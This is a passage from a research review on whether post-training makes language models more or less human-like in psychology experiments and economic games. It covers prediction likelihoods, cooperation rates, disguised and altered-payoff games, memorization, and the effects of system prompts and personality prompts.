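*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their aligned versions across experimental psychology. Its dataset, Psych-201, holds transcripts from hundreds of experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one participant's entire session, from the instructions to the last answer. The experiments include memory and language tasks, moral judgment, risky choice and economic games.

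They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, where the value for each response is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. Lower scores are better. They compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions, and expressed each difference as Cohen's d.

Base models did better than their aligned versions in almost every comparison, at every model size. Their average advantage (d) was 0.11 over models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 over reasoning models and 0.07 over models that can also process images. These effects are small but consistent. By contrast, aligned models' correlations in bargaining were near zero, which suggests that alignment hurts performance far more in some games than in the typical psychology experiment.

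Training for human approval can't be the only thing that makes post-trained models worse at predicting people. Reasoning training involves no human approval, yet reasoning models were at least as far from their base versions as instruction-following models were.

Among Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the gap has also widened over time, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. This trend may not hold for other companies' models, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if each round of post-training made models more human, as Gu suggests for chatbots' play.

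Binz and colleagues ran all models without chat templates in their main test because even the post-trained models predicted people better that way. With the templates, instruction-following models did worse in all three families, most of all in Qwen3. This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' finding that their ratio shrinks when both versions read plain text. A chat template marks the next words as the assistant's, so it isn't surprising that the model gets worse at predicting what someone else will say. People nearly always use such a template when they use a chatbot or have it play a game.

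Binz and colleagues report that post-training made predictions worse in every domain, including economic games. The effect varied between models and was largest in reasoning and language tasks, but they give no overall figure for the games. Their data overlap with those of Shapira and colleagues, since both include the repeated games from Akata and colleagues and the same collection of one-shot games. The two studies are therefore not fully independent, yet they seem to disagree about one-shot games. One reason could be that a transcript in Psych-201 covers a whole session. If the session includes many one-shot games, the model can use the person's earlier choices to predict later ones, even though no single game has a history of its own.

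Training after pretraining doesn't have to make a model worse at this task. Centaur, a Llama model that researchers fine-tuned on human choices from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people better than its base model in experiments outside its training data, with an average d of 0.28. Whether such training helps or hurts evidently depends on what it rewards. By contrast, giving models a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details hardly helped them predict that person, with an effect between −0.02 and 0.02 for both base and instruction-following models.

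Studies outside games have similar findings. Shapira and colleagues report that, according to Suh and colleagues (2025), aligned models are much worse than base models at predicting answers to opinion surveys without special training. They also cite Itzhak and colleagues (2024), who found that instruction tuning introduced cognitive biases that the base models lacked. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) likewise describe "amplified cognitive biases" in language models' moral decisions. These results suggest that post-training adds some errors of a different kind, rather than simply replacing human error with correct or approved answers.

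### Overconfidence

A model can correctly predict which choice is more common and still get a low likelihood score because it is overconfident. Suppose that people accept 70% of the time in one situation and 30% in another, and that the two situations are equally common. A well-calibrated model forecasts 70% and 30%, while an overconfident one forecasts 99% and 1%. The table compares both models with a coin toss.

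| Forecast | Share of decisions predicted correctly | Correlation with decisions | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 70% | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 99% and 1% | 70% | 0.4 | 1.39 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | none | 0.69 |

The overconfident model correctly identifies which situation makes acceptance more likely, but its likelihood score is much worse than that of a coin toss because it assigns almost no probability to what people do in 30% of cases. Post-training often makes models more certain of their answers, as the theory of preference training predicts, so overconfidence could account for a good part of the gap in Psych-201.

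Binz and colleagues tested whether overconfidence was the sole cause by measuring accuracy on the experiments with a fixed set of options. Post-trained models were consistently less accurate than base models. Overconfidence is therefore not the sole cause, because it alone would leave a model's most probable answer, and so its accuracy, unchanged.

How much it contributes is still unknown. Researchers could find out by recalibrating each model before scoring it, for instance by dividing its log odds by a constant chosen on separate data. In the example, a constant of about 5.4 turns 99% into 70% and removes the whole difference. Binz and colleagues report no such test. Recalibration would probably shrink the gap but not eliminate it, because this kind of recalibration can't change which of two answers a model gives the higher probability.

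This objection applies less to the correlations of Shapira and colleagues. In the example, both models have the same correlation. When situations vary more, extreme forecasts can lower the correlation, but they can't bring it below zero as long as people accept more often where the model's forecast is higher. Many aligned models had correlations at or below zero in bargaining and negotiation, so they must have been wrong about which offers people would accept. The example also shows that a base model's correlation of 0.4 is better than it sounds, because individual decisions are partly unpredictable and even forecasts that matched the true probabilities may not have a higher correlation.

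### Asking for percentages

Both studies took forecasts from next-token probabilities. An aligned model can also state its forecast in words, which can change how it compares with its base model. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas, risky choices and other tasks, and had 45 models predict how groups of people would answer each question. They used token probabilities for base models but asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages, such as 30% for option A and 70% for option B, because those models' stated percentages were substantially more accurate than their token probabilities.

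On this test, instruction-tuned models above roughly 10B parameters generally did better than their base versions, while smaller ones often did worse. The 32B version of OLMo 2 scored 15.9 as a base model and 19.8 after preference training, on a scale where 0 is as good as treating all options as equally likely and 100 is perfect. The strongest model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8. In the games of Shapira and colleagues, however, the advantage of base models grew with model size. Differences in how the researchers obtained the forecasts probably explain part of the disagreement.

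Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions question by question. Tuning helped most where people largely agree, by up to 40 points, and the benefit fell almost linearly as disagreement grew. It reached zero at a normalized entropy of about 0.8 (1 is an even split), which is a 76% to 24% split on a two-option question. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, about 37% of people cooperate, an entropy of 0.95. If the pattern holds for games, instruction tuning should make a model worse at predicting cooperation in this game and better at predicting a choice that nearly everybody makes.

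A statistical method called mediation analysis separated two effects of tuning. Tuning narrowed the models' forecasts, which made them less like the human distribution and lowered the score by 1.7 points on average. It also raised the score by 6.5 points in other ways, probably because tuned models are better at doing what the question asks. The narrowing supports the compression claim for predictions.

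These results don't refute those from the repeated games, because SimBench's questions are all single-turn and so resemble the one-shot tasks in which Shapira and colleagues also found that aligned models do better. Predicting what share of a large group picks an option also differs from predicting a particular person's next move from their earlier ones. Having aligned models state percentages for the decisions in the bargaining and negotiation transcripts would settle the matter, but none of the three studies did this.

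### Training stages that play the games themselves

Few studies make base models and models from intermediate training stages play economic games, rather than only predict them. One of these, *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026), tested seven lines of open models, all 8B or smaller, at three stages: the base model, the version after SFT, and an aligned version after further training. That further training was DPO or RLHF in most of the lines, but for DeepSeekMath it was reinforcement learning on mathematics.

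Copies of one model played each other for 200 rounds. The prompt gave a 99% chance that another round would follow and included an instruction to maximize points in the long run. At each decision, the model saw either the last two rounds or the last 40. It wrote a short rationale and then chose an action.

The table shows the percentage of the time the models chose the cooperative action when they could see 40 rounds. The figures are averages over four payoff levels and all seven lines. In the common-pool game, players cooperate by taking less from a shared resource. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player has to give up some payoff for everyone to benefit. In the assurance game, joining a project benefits a player only if enough others join.

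| Game | Base | After SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Common-pool resource | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (three players) | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Assurance | 87 | 76 | 78 |

Post-training made these models less cooperative in all five games. Most of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, before any preference training. In the prisoner's dilemma, SFT accounts for 40 points of the 44-point drop. In the traveler's dilemma, however, where two players each claim an amount and the lower claimant gets a bonus, the post-trained versions made higher claims than the base models. High claims leave both players better off if both make them.

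Liu and colleagues did not collect human data, so their results can only be compared roughly with how people play. In the public goods game, post-training reduced contributions from 58% to about the 38% that Affonso cites for people. In the prisoner's dilemma, it reduced cooperation from 54% to 10%, which is below most human averages. By the formula for repeated games, cooperation can be an equilibrium at all the payoffs tested if the probability that the game continues is at least 91%, and here it is 99%. People tend to cooperate more under such conditions, so they would probably cooperate much more than 10% of the time.

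The base models' cooperation rates may not reflect a cooperative disposition. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 53% to 54% of the time at every payoff level, about what chance would produce. Their higher rates in other games show that they weren't always choosing at random, but in most games their choices barely depended on the payoffs. The post-trained versions responded more to payoffs. When the return on a contribution to the public good was halved, contributions fell by about 10 points after SFT but only 3 points in the base models. People also contribute less when the private return is lower. Post-training therefore made the models' response to incentives somewhat more human, even where it moved their average behavior away from people's.

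The study mainly aimed to measure how cooperation changes when players can see more of the past. Going from two visible rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points in aligned models. The 3-point difference between the SFT and aligned models is not statistically significant. The larger effect of SFT appears in six of the seven lines. Liu and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop may explain the decline, in which a model that withdraws after a defection gives its partner a reason to withdraw too.

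Preference training may affect isolated decisions more than repeated ones. Aligned models contributed almost 9 percentage points more often than the SFT versions in a single round of the public goods game with no history, but about 1 point less often in the 200-round game. The same pattern appeared in the volunteer's dilemma and the common-pool game, though with large differences between model lines. If this pattern holds up, single-decision tests, which include nearly all ultimatum and dictator experiments with chatbots, will make preference training look more favourable to cooperation than it is in repeated play.

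Liu and colleagues followed one of the lines, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages of training. After RLHF, a stage of reinforcement learning for following instructions raised cooperation again in both single decisions and repeated play. The model remained more sensitive to a long history than its base version. Comparing only the base model with the final release would not have shown these changes in opposite directions during training.

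## Training data and familiar games

Pretraining text may be enough to explain why chat models resemble people in economic games, without any effect from RLHF. That text describes how people share money, keep promises and take revenge, and it includes papers, textbooks and lecture notes about the games themselves.

This explanation has three versions, which predict different behavior. In the first, general imitation, a model has read so many accounts of sharing and bargaining that it responds to a new situation roughly as people would, even if no one has studied that situation. In the second, recall of results, the model recognizes the ultimatum game and makes the offer that papers report, 40% or half of the money. In the third, recall of the textbook solution, the model recognizes the game but gives the textbook answer, such as offering the minimum in the ultimatum game or defecting in the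 prisoner's dilemma. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), an early paper on using models in place of human participants, compares a model with this kind of shallow memory to a bad student who has memorized that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma and doesn't know what to do when the payoffs change.

| Version | Base model | Disguised game | Unfamiliar payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
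| General imitation | Plays like people if the prompt reads like a record of human behaviour | Changes its choices only as people would | Adjusts as people would |
| Recall of results | Gives the published figure when it recognizes the game | Loses the published figure | Keeps the published figure even where it no longer makes sense |
| Recall of the textbook solution | Gives the equilibrium when it recognizes the game | Loses the equilibrium unless it can work it out | Keeps the old equilibrium |

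Teo (2026) sets out the textbook version most explicitly in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*. In this theory, a person's choice is the textbook solution plus a term δ, which captures the systematic effects of limited human reasoning. A language model retrieves the solution from its training text without doing the reasoning, so its δ should be close to zero in well-known games. In new games, the model should make errors that differ from human ones.

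The theory that models recite textbook answers fits competitive games, where Affonso's 25 models came close to equilibrium, but it fits sharing and cooperation badly. A model reciting the textbook would defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and keep all the money in the dictator game. Teo cites a study by Brookins and DeBacker in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, far more often than people do, and was also fairer than people in the dictator game.

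### The Federal Reserve masking experiment

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested how language models behave when a familiar game no longer looks like one. It used ten open-weight models: three from Mistral (one 7B and two 24B), three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 (14B), Google's Gemma 3 27B, OLMo 2 13B, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. In its version of the dictator game, the other player can refuse the offer, but the proposer then keeps the whole pot, so the proposer maximizes its payoff by offering zero.

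When the prompt cast the model as the proposer, "Player A", eight of the ten offered between 44% and 54% on average. Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick offered almost nothing. Cook and colleagues then estimated how strongly each model dislikes inequality, using a formula from Fehr and Schmidt. If the proposer offers a share p, the outcome is worth

(1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0),

where α measures dislike of having more than the other player and β dislike of having less. Keeping everything is worth 1 − α and an equal split is worth ½, so a proposer prefers the equal split if α is above ½.

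The paper reports its estimates as logarithms. Converted back, α is about 1.5 for the standard Phi 4 and 3.7 for OLMo 2, with most of the other models in between, but only 0.17 for Maverick. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied. For people, Cook and colleagues cite 0.42 for α and 0.49 for β. Fehr and Schmidt's original formula swaps the two letters, so there is some doubt about which human figure belongs to which term. Both figures are far below every model's estimated α except Maverick's.

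These values are too extreme to take literally as preferences. OLMo 2's β is 1.1, which under the formula implies that it prefers giving everything away (worth −1.1) to keeping everything (worth −2.7). Any model that nearly always answers "0.5" will produce such values, whatever the reason for its answer, because the formula can represent that consistency only as a strong dislike of every other split.

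Cook and colleagues disguised the game by keeping its mathematics and changing the story. In one version, a traveller can sell leftover yen to an acquaintance at a discount p or exchange them elsewhere at full value. In another, a landlord can cut a tenant's rent by p, but would receive the full rent even if the tenant left. A third involves a currency trader and an institutional buyer.

The table shows the offers in per cent for five models. The offers are regression estimates for a very small pot and a model that gives no reasons. Most of the disguised prompts ask for advice, so the first column shows what the models recommended that Player A offer in the undisguised game. The rent story had two wordings.

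| Model | Undisguised game | Selling yen | Cutting the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53.3 | 38.5 | 21.6 and 5.9 |
| Phi 4 | 52.3 | 53.1 | 16.0 and 6.2 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8 | 16.3 | 22.5 and 23.0 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5 | 12.6 | 25.8 and 27.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.1 and 12.4 |

Offers mostly moved towards self-interest, as Cook and colleagues report, but not always. Phi 4 gave the same advice about yen as about the pot, and Gemma 3's offers were more generous in the rent story. The five models' offers were also more alike in that story, ranging from 13% to 26% in one wording, compared with 0% to 53% in the undisguised game. This would make sense if Gemma 3 associated the undisguised game with the textbook solution and the others with fair division, while all five associated the rent story with ordinary business.

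Both Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, offered nothing in the yen and trading stories, while Scout offered 44% as Player A. The change from playing to advising could account for the whole drop, because both models recommended only about 1% when they advised Player A in the undisguised game.

The masking results are good evidence against a fixed preference for equal splits, but weaker evidence that the models recall the dictator game from their training data, because the new stories also change what a person would do. Hardly anyone gives a bank half the value of a currency position, so a model that imitates people in general wouldn't either, even if its training data contained nothing about the dictator game. Cook and colleagues had no people play the disguised versions, and they say they did not try to separate the models' knowledge from their preferences.

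They chose stories that imply more social distance, because people give less to strangers. But making the buyer of the yen a best friend instead of an acquaintance changed the average offer by no more than about 2 percentage points. This kind of social distance therefore doesn't seem to explain the lower offers, and a model that imitated people in general would probably have offered the friend more.

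The models' stated reasons point more directly to recall. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is an experimental finding about the ultimatum game, and it is irrelevant here because the proposer loses nothing if the other player refuses. Gemma 3 defended a tiny offer as "betting you'll accept something rather than nothing", which is the textbook argument for the ultimatum game's theoretical solution. Both models apparently mistook an unfamiliar game for this famous one.

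A control game shows that at least some of the models weren't just repeating memorized answers. In the "pie game", one player divides the pot and the other chooses which part to take, so even a selfish divider should split it equally. Gemma 3 recommended 49% in the pie game and 0% in the dictator game, which is correct for a selfish player in both. OLMo 2 recommended 50% and 53%, which suggests that it didn't distinguish between the two games.

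Cook and colleagues also disguised a single-player task in which a worker decides whether to accept a job or wait for a better one. Many models immediately recognized the original version as the McCall model, a standard problem in economics. Gemma 3 and both 24B Mistral models appeared more patient in the original than in a disguised version about selling a financial asset, while OLMo 2 and Phi 4 appeared less patient. If recognition caused these differences, it can affect models in opposite ways.

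### Payoffs that contradict the published result

Changing a game's payoffs tests recall better than changing its story, because the new payoffs make the published answer wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changed the payoffs in tests of twelve open-weight models, the largest with 32B parameters.

Bin Tareaf altered the ultimatum game so that the responder gets 40 of the 100 points by refusing. A player trying to maximise points should therefore refuse any offer below 40. In the ordinary game, people often refuse offers below about a third of the total, so a model that copies this behaviour from its training data should refuse 30 but accept 33 and 37. Only offers between 30 and 40 can distinguish the two explanations. In a first design, most models never received such an offer because each model also made the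 offers. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each.

In the altered game, where refusing an offer earned 40 points, only R1-Distill, the one model with reasoning training, clearly followed the payoffs. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in over 95% of games and accepted 40 or more. Two others raised their threshold, Qwen3-14B from 25 to 33 and Qwen2.5-7B from 33 to 40. Bin Tareaf counts both as falling short, although Qwen2.5-7B's new threshold loses no points, since accepting an offer of 40 earns the same as refusing it. Two models lowered their threshold, three didn't change it, and another three had no identifiable threshold in the altered game. One of those last three, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer, even 10 points.

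The remaining model, Qwen3-32B, refused an offer of 30 and accepted 33, as it would if it were recalling human behaviour. Bin Tareaf calls this the clearest case of a memorized boundary. But Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game, where the human result should have been easiest to recall. It may instead have responded to the new payoff for refusing but miscalculated its size. Qwen3-14B's new threshold of 33 is also about a third of the pie, yet Bin Tareaf reads it as a partial response to the incentive. With so few offers between 30 and 40, memorization and a partial response are hard to distinguish.

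The altered prisoner's dilemma gives a clearer sign of recall. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned more than defecting in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Last-round defection is familiar from the ordinary game, both in theory and among people, but here it only loses points. Three of the ten models with usable data showed this pattern.

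Most of the models, however, did not reproduce well-known results even in the ordinary games. In public goods experiments, people typically contribute about half of their endowment at first and less in later rounds. Eight of eleven models matched the human figure in the first round, but only one model's contributions fell after that, and seven models contributed more at the end than at the start. A model reproducing the published results from its training data would presumably reproduce the decline as well. Half is also an obvious first contribution for a model whose training data did not include the experiment.

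Models agreed quickly in Bin Tareaf's naming game partly because of the layout of the prompt. In the game, 24 copies of a model meet in pairs and try to settle on one of ten names. Six models agreed almost at once, which Bin Tareaf first mistook for recall of a published experiment. But every copy had seen the names in the same order, and in the runs that Bin Tareaf could check, they had all picked the first name. When each copy saw the names in its own random order, most models still agreed but took one and a half to two and a half times as long.

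These models are small, and only one had reasoning training, so the results may not hold for leading models. R1-Distill's success suggests that reasoning training can make a model respond to the payoffs it is given. The training did not make R1-Distill more humanlike, since it cooperated 73% of the time in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, above the 20% to 50% that Bin Tareaf cites for people.

### Memory probes and new games

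Researchers can also test whether a model has memorized a game by prompting it to reproduce the instructions. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) reports this test for the 11–20 game, in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money. Each player receives the amount requested, and a player who requests exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus of 20 units. The models could not reproduce this game's instructions, but were generally perfect at reproducing those of classic games that test the same kind of reasoning. They also chose differently from people in the 11–20 game. The paper suggests that the human-like results in the classic games may therefore come from memorization.

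This is a sensible inference, but a model can know a game's results without being able to repeat its instructions. Newer models also match human choices more closely. In Bin Tareaf's tests, larger Qwen3 models came closer to the distribution of human choices, and the 32B model came closer than any other model tested in the 11–20 game. Larger models reason better, but they also remember more, and the game's original results have been public since 2012, so either reasoning or memory could explain the improvement.

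Bin Tareaf also asked each model, outside the games, whether it could name the experiment from its instructions. The answers did not predict any of the behaviour he measured. This is evidence against the simple explanation that a model plays like people because it recognizes the experiment. It doesn't rule out recall, since a model can recognize a game without using that information, or reproduce a common answer without being able to name its source.

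A game that nobody has written about should avoid the problem altogether. *GENSTRAT* (2026) creates such games with a program that generates the rules and lets researchers set the complexity. An earlier benchmark, gg-bench, has language models invent games and measures how often a model beats an opponent trained by self-play. Both can show whether a model's strategic skill extends to unfamiliar games. But they measure skill rather than resemblance to people, and a model could play a new game well without playing it as a person would.

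*General Social Agents* (2025) comes closer to testing general imitation, although it concerns prediction rather than play. It tuned prompts on the results of published dictator games, guided by an economic theory of social preferences, then used them to predict how people would choose in new three-player games that were not in the model's training text. It reports that the approach worked. Models seem to have some knowledge of human sharing that isn't tied to a particular experiment. However, the tuning supplied human data and a theory, so the result doesn't show that a model would play like people without such help.

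Comparing languages and cultures could be another way to test whether a model recalls published results or imitates people more generally. Bin Tareaf notes that the human benchmarks come overwhelmingly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. A model that recalls published results should therefore make those participants' typical offers in any language. If models imitate people more generally, one trained mainly on text from a society with different bargaining habits should offer what people in that society offer.

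### Stated reasons and the "Parrot Mode"

Araujo and Uhlig consider whether models merely copy answers from the experimental literature, a possibility they call "Parrot Mode". They dismiss it in a footnote because the reasons the models gave suggest that copying plays little or no role.

The models' stated reasons can't support this conclusion. Araujo and Uhlig warn later in the paper that a stated reason doesn't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. They also report that a fair number of the answers use terms from game theory, sometimes wrongly. Some models recommended "tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games, in a game with a single round, or claimed that giving away most of the money was a Nash equilibrium. One would expect such mistakes from a model that partly remembers a textbook. A model could also copy from the literature both an offer of half and the explanation that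 it is fair.

Araujo and Uhlig's answer format put the reason before the offer, so the reason could have influenced the offer. Cook and colleagues used the same order but also ran their prompts without asking for reasons. In the undisguised dictator game, leaving out the reason changed the average offer by no more than about 6 percentage points for any model, and usually by much less, so the models evidently didn't need to write a reason to arrive at their usual offer. In the yen story, however, OLMo 2's offer fell by 21 points when it had to give a reason. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* also found discrepancies between models' stated reasons and their actions.

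*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) also argues against memorization, and its evidence goes beyond the models' stated reasons. In tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models often worked out what kind of opponent they faced and adjusted to it. They also had distinctive styles of play, and some of their opponents were other language models, which the literature did not explain how to play against. Adjusting to an opponent is harder to copy from training data than a single number, although published advice on playing against common strategies is easy to find.

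The models' offers are better evidence than their stated reasons. Llama 3.2 3B gave away 68% on average in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment. Copying from the literature can't explain that figure, because it matches neither the published human result nor the textbook solution. Copying is still a plausible explanation for the models that offered about half, and for GPT-5 mini's tiny offers, which came with the textbook argument as justification.

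### How pretraining and RLHF could work together

Pretraining and RLHF could together explain the equal split. Under the tilt formula, preference training only reweights the answers the starting model already gives. Pretraining could therefore make the equal split one of several likely answers, and preference training could then make it much more likely than the others.

The same formula shows how RLHF could produce fair offers that disappear when the game is disguised. Suppose the starting model offers half 40% of the time and nothing 10% of the time in the dictator game. In the yen story, it offers half 2% of the time and nothing 80% of the time. Suppose training then gives an offer of half 3 points more reward than an offer of nothing in both settings, with β = 1. This multiplies the odds of half against nothing by about 20. Half becomes about 80 times as likely as nothing in the dictator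 game, but nothing is still about twice as likely as half in the yen story. Raters may also reward different answers in the two settings, since an equal split is kind in a game but poor advice for someone selling currency.

The masking experiment therefore doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of fair offers, but it is evidence that neither RLHF nor the training data gave the models a stable preference over who gets how much. With an α above ½, Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts an equal split in every version of the game, because the money at stake is the same, yet OLMo 2's offers fell from 53% to as little as 6%. People's choices also depend on how experimenters describe a game, so this instability isn't necessarily unlike human behaviour. Still, it makes a fair offer in the standard game weak evidence of what the model will do elsewhere.

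Models do seem to draw on something more general than a memorized number. Cook and colleagues gave models pairs of currency-trading prompts that differed only in whether they called for a fair agent or a rationally optimizing one, and recorded the difference in the models' internal activity. Adding or subtracting this difference while a model played the ordinary dictator game moved its offers towards nothing or towards half. At extreme strengths, the intervention changed the offers of even Gemma 3, which otherwise never gave anything. The models thus represent the choice between fairness and self-interest similarly in both settings, and the description of the game affects which one they choose.

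None of these experiments compares a base model with its aligned version, and the evidence from studies that do is mixed. The base models Liu and colleagues tested cooperated about half the time in the prisoner's dilemma whatever the payoffs, which fits none of the three versions well. Shapira and colleagues found that aligned models' forecasts of one-shot games were closer to equilibrium than base models' forecasts, so post-training may make textbook knowledge easier to retrieve.

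The fully open OLMo 2 would be well suited to a direct test of whether recall or RLHF explains the equal split. Researchers could search its training data for descriptions of each game, then have the base, SFT and preference-trained versions play it in three forms: standard, disguised and with altered payoffs. If the base version already favoured the equal split in the standard form but not in the disguised one, recall would be the better explanation. If the equal split became common only after preference training, and did so in all three forms, the evidence that RLHF caused it would be much stronger.

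## Prompts, assigned roles and the form of the answer

Pretraining and RLHF change a model's weights, but two factors that don't change the weights could also explain humanlike play. The prompt may steer the model towards human choices, or the way experimenters collect and score its choices may make them look more or less human. If either effect is large, a test with one prompt and one answer format partly measures the experimenters' own decisions.

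### Neutral wordings and system prompts

A chat model usually reads a system prompt before the user's message. The system prompt contains standing instructions from whoever runs the model, such as the hidden instructions in consumer chatbots.

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) studied how such instructions affect giving in the dictator game. They tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which now have successors. To avoid relying on one phrasing, they wrote ten neutral versions of the task and ran each ten times. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time. The system prompts ranged from an empty one and "You are a helpful assistant." to the long prompts used in the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini products.

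Most models typically chose an equal split whatever the prompt, amount or unit. When they didn't, they usually gave more than half, and Gemini, Grok 3 mini and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money. Only Qwen 2.5 7B tended to keep more for itself.

Short system prompts had little effect on nearly all the models, but some long ones had a larger effect. DeepSeek's prompt made four models markedly more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, and Grok's prompt did the same for three. Claude's prompt changed little. The paper lists Llama and DeepSeek among the models that became more generous but elsewhere describes them as stable. Gemini was erratic and gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" for the currency than when it used "Bitcoin".

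Gu's chatbots presumably ran with product prompts of this kind, while Araujo and Uhlig used a system prompt that specified only the answer format. If product prompts also raise offers in the ultimatum game, they could explain part of the gap between the two groups of models. They are less likely to explain why none of Gu's chatbots gave away more than half on average, because the long prompts that had an effect increased giving.

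### Giving a model a human identity

Polachek and colleagues found that most models offered more when a prompt repeated the request to answer as a human. A detailed description of a person might work better than the word "human". *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) tested this in the dictator game with GPT-4o and open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3 families. In each trial, the prompt gave the model a random identity, with an age, gender, education, income, occupation and other details from US surveys. It also assigned one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. In some trials the model played as this person, and in others it predicted what such a person would do.

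Assigning identities to the models did not make the distribution of their choices match people's. Most models gave either nothing or half, although the choices of Llama 3.1 70B were more spread out. In Engel's meta-analysis, 36% of people give nothing, 17% give half, 5% give everything and about 42% give some other amount.

The comparison with Engel's data is imperfect. In the standard game, the recipient starts with nothing, but in Ma's version both players start with the same sum and the dictator divides an additional amount, so a recipient who is given nothing still has money. This might make people more likely to give nothing too, but it would not explain why so few of the models' gifts fell between nothing and half.

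Ma also checked whether each factor in the identity and the situation changed giving in the same direction as in human studies. Llama 3.1 405B matched people on 10 of 14 factors, but GPT-4o matched them on only two. The situation usually had a more humanlike effect than the identity. Most models gave more to friends and to strangers they would meet afterwards, and less when the rules let them take money. But a higher household income made the Gemma and Llama models more generous and the Phi and Qwen models less generous.

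Ma suggests that GPT-4o may react so differently from people to demographic details because developers tried to remove stereotypes. If so, part of its training made it less humanlike in this respect, but this is a guess without a base model for comparison.

The models were similarly inconsistent when they predicted people's behaviour instead of playing as people, and GPT-4o matched people on four factors. Ma also cites a study by Capraro and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4o overestimated how altruistic people are in dictator games. The normative bias that Shapira and colleagues propose would lead an aligned model to make this error, but a base model might make it too, since people may write about generosity more often than they practise it.

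### Personality prompts

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models with 1B to 20B parameters a personality more closely related to sharing, then tested them in an ultimatum game over €40. Each prompt assigned a level from 1 to 5 on the "Dark Factor", a psychological measure of how readily someone pursues their own interests at other people's expense. The prompts ranged from describing a person who prioritizes fairness and cooperation (level 1) to one who ruthlessly pursues their own interests (level 5).

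As proposer, a model chose between an equal split and keeping €32. As responder, it could accept or refuse an offer of €8. The table shows the models' average choices in per cent. The acceptance rate at level 2 follows from the rates at the other levels and the overall average of 80%.

| Assigned level of selfishness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers an equal split | 91 | 77 | 42 | 18 | 17 |
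| Responder accepts €8 of €40 | 69 | 78 | 92 | 86 | 75 |

The human data come from an earlier experiment with 4,166 people who had answered a Dark Factor questionnaire. The share who offered an equal split fell from 90% at the lowest Dark Factor level to 34% at the highest, so the models showed the same pattern as people, but more strongly.

Averaged over all levels, the models offered an equal split 49% of the time and people 81%. Ferraz and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models are more selfish by default. But they ran the same number of trials at each level, while most people must have scored near the bottom of the scale for their average to reach 81%. The 49% therefore depends on how often the experimenters told the models to be selfish.

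Differences between models were large as well. Over all levels, a DeepSeek model with 1.5B parameters offered an equal split 94% of the time and Gemma 3 1B only 2%. Ferraz and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in choices came from each source:

| Source of variation | Proposers | Responders |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned personality | 37% | 4% |
| Model | 23% | 42% |
| Differences in how models react to the personality | 22% | 26% |

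The prompt therefore affected offers more than the choice of model did, while the choice of model had more effect on acceptances. The proportions would change with milder descriptions or more similar models, so they don't measure how important prompts are in general.

In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 reacted even more sharply. They always offered an equal split at levels 1 and 2 and never at level 3 or above, although level 3 describes someone who balances their own interests with those of others. People's offers changed much more gradually.

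In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each complete a standard personality questionnaire 20 times. All three averaged between 4.2 and 4.3 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with 3.7 for people. The models then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed programs, with or without their own personality scores in the prompt.

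Adding the questionnaire scores to the prompt made all three models more cooperative. Without the scores, GPT-5 often cooperated with a cooperative partner until the final round and then defected, but with them it cooperated almost all the time. If the questionnaire had measured a disposition that already governed the models' play, adding the scores should have changed little. The questionnaire probably measured how the models describe themselves, and that description affected their choices only once it was in the prompt.

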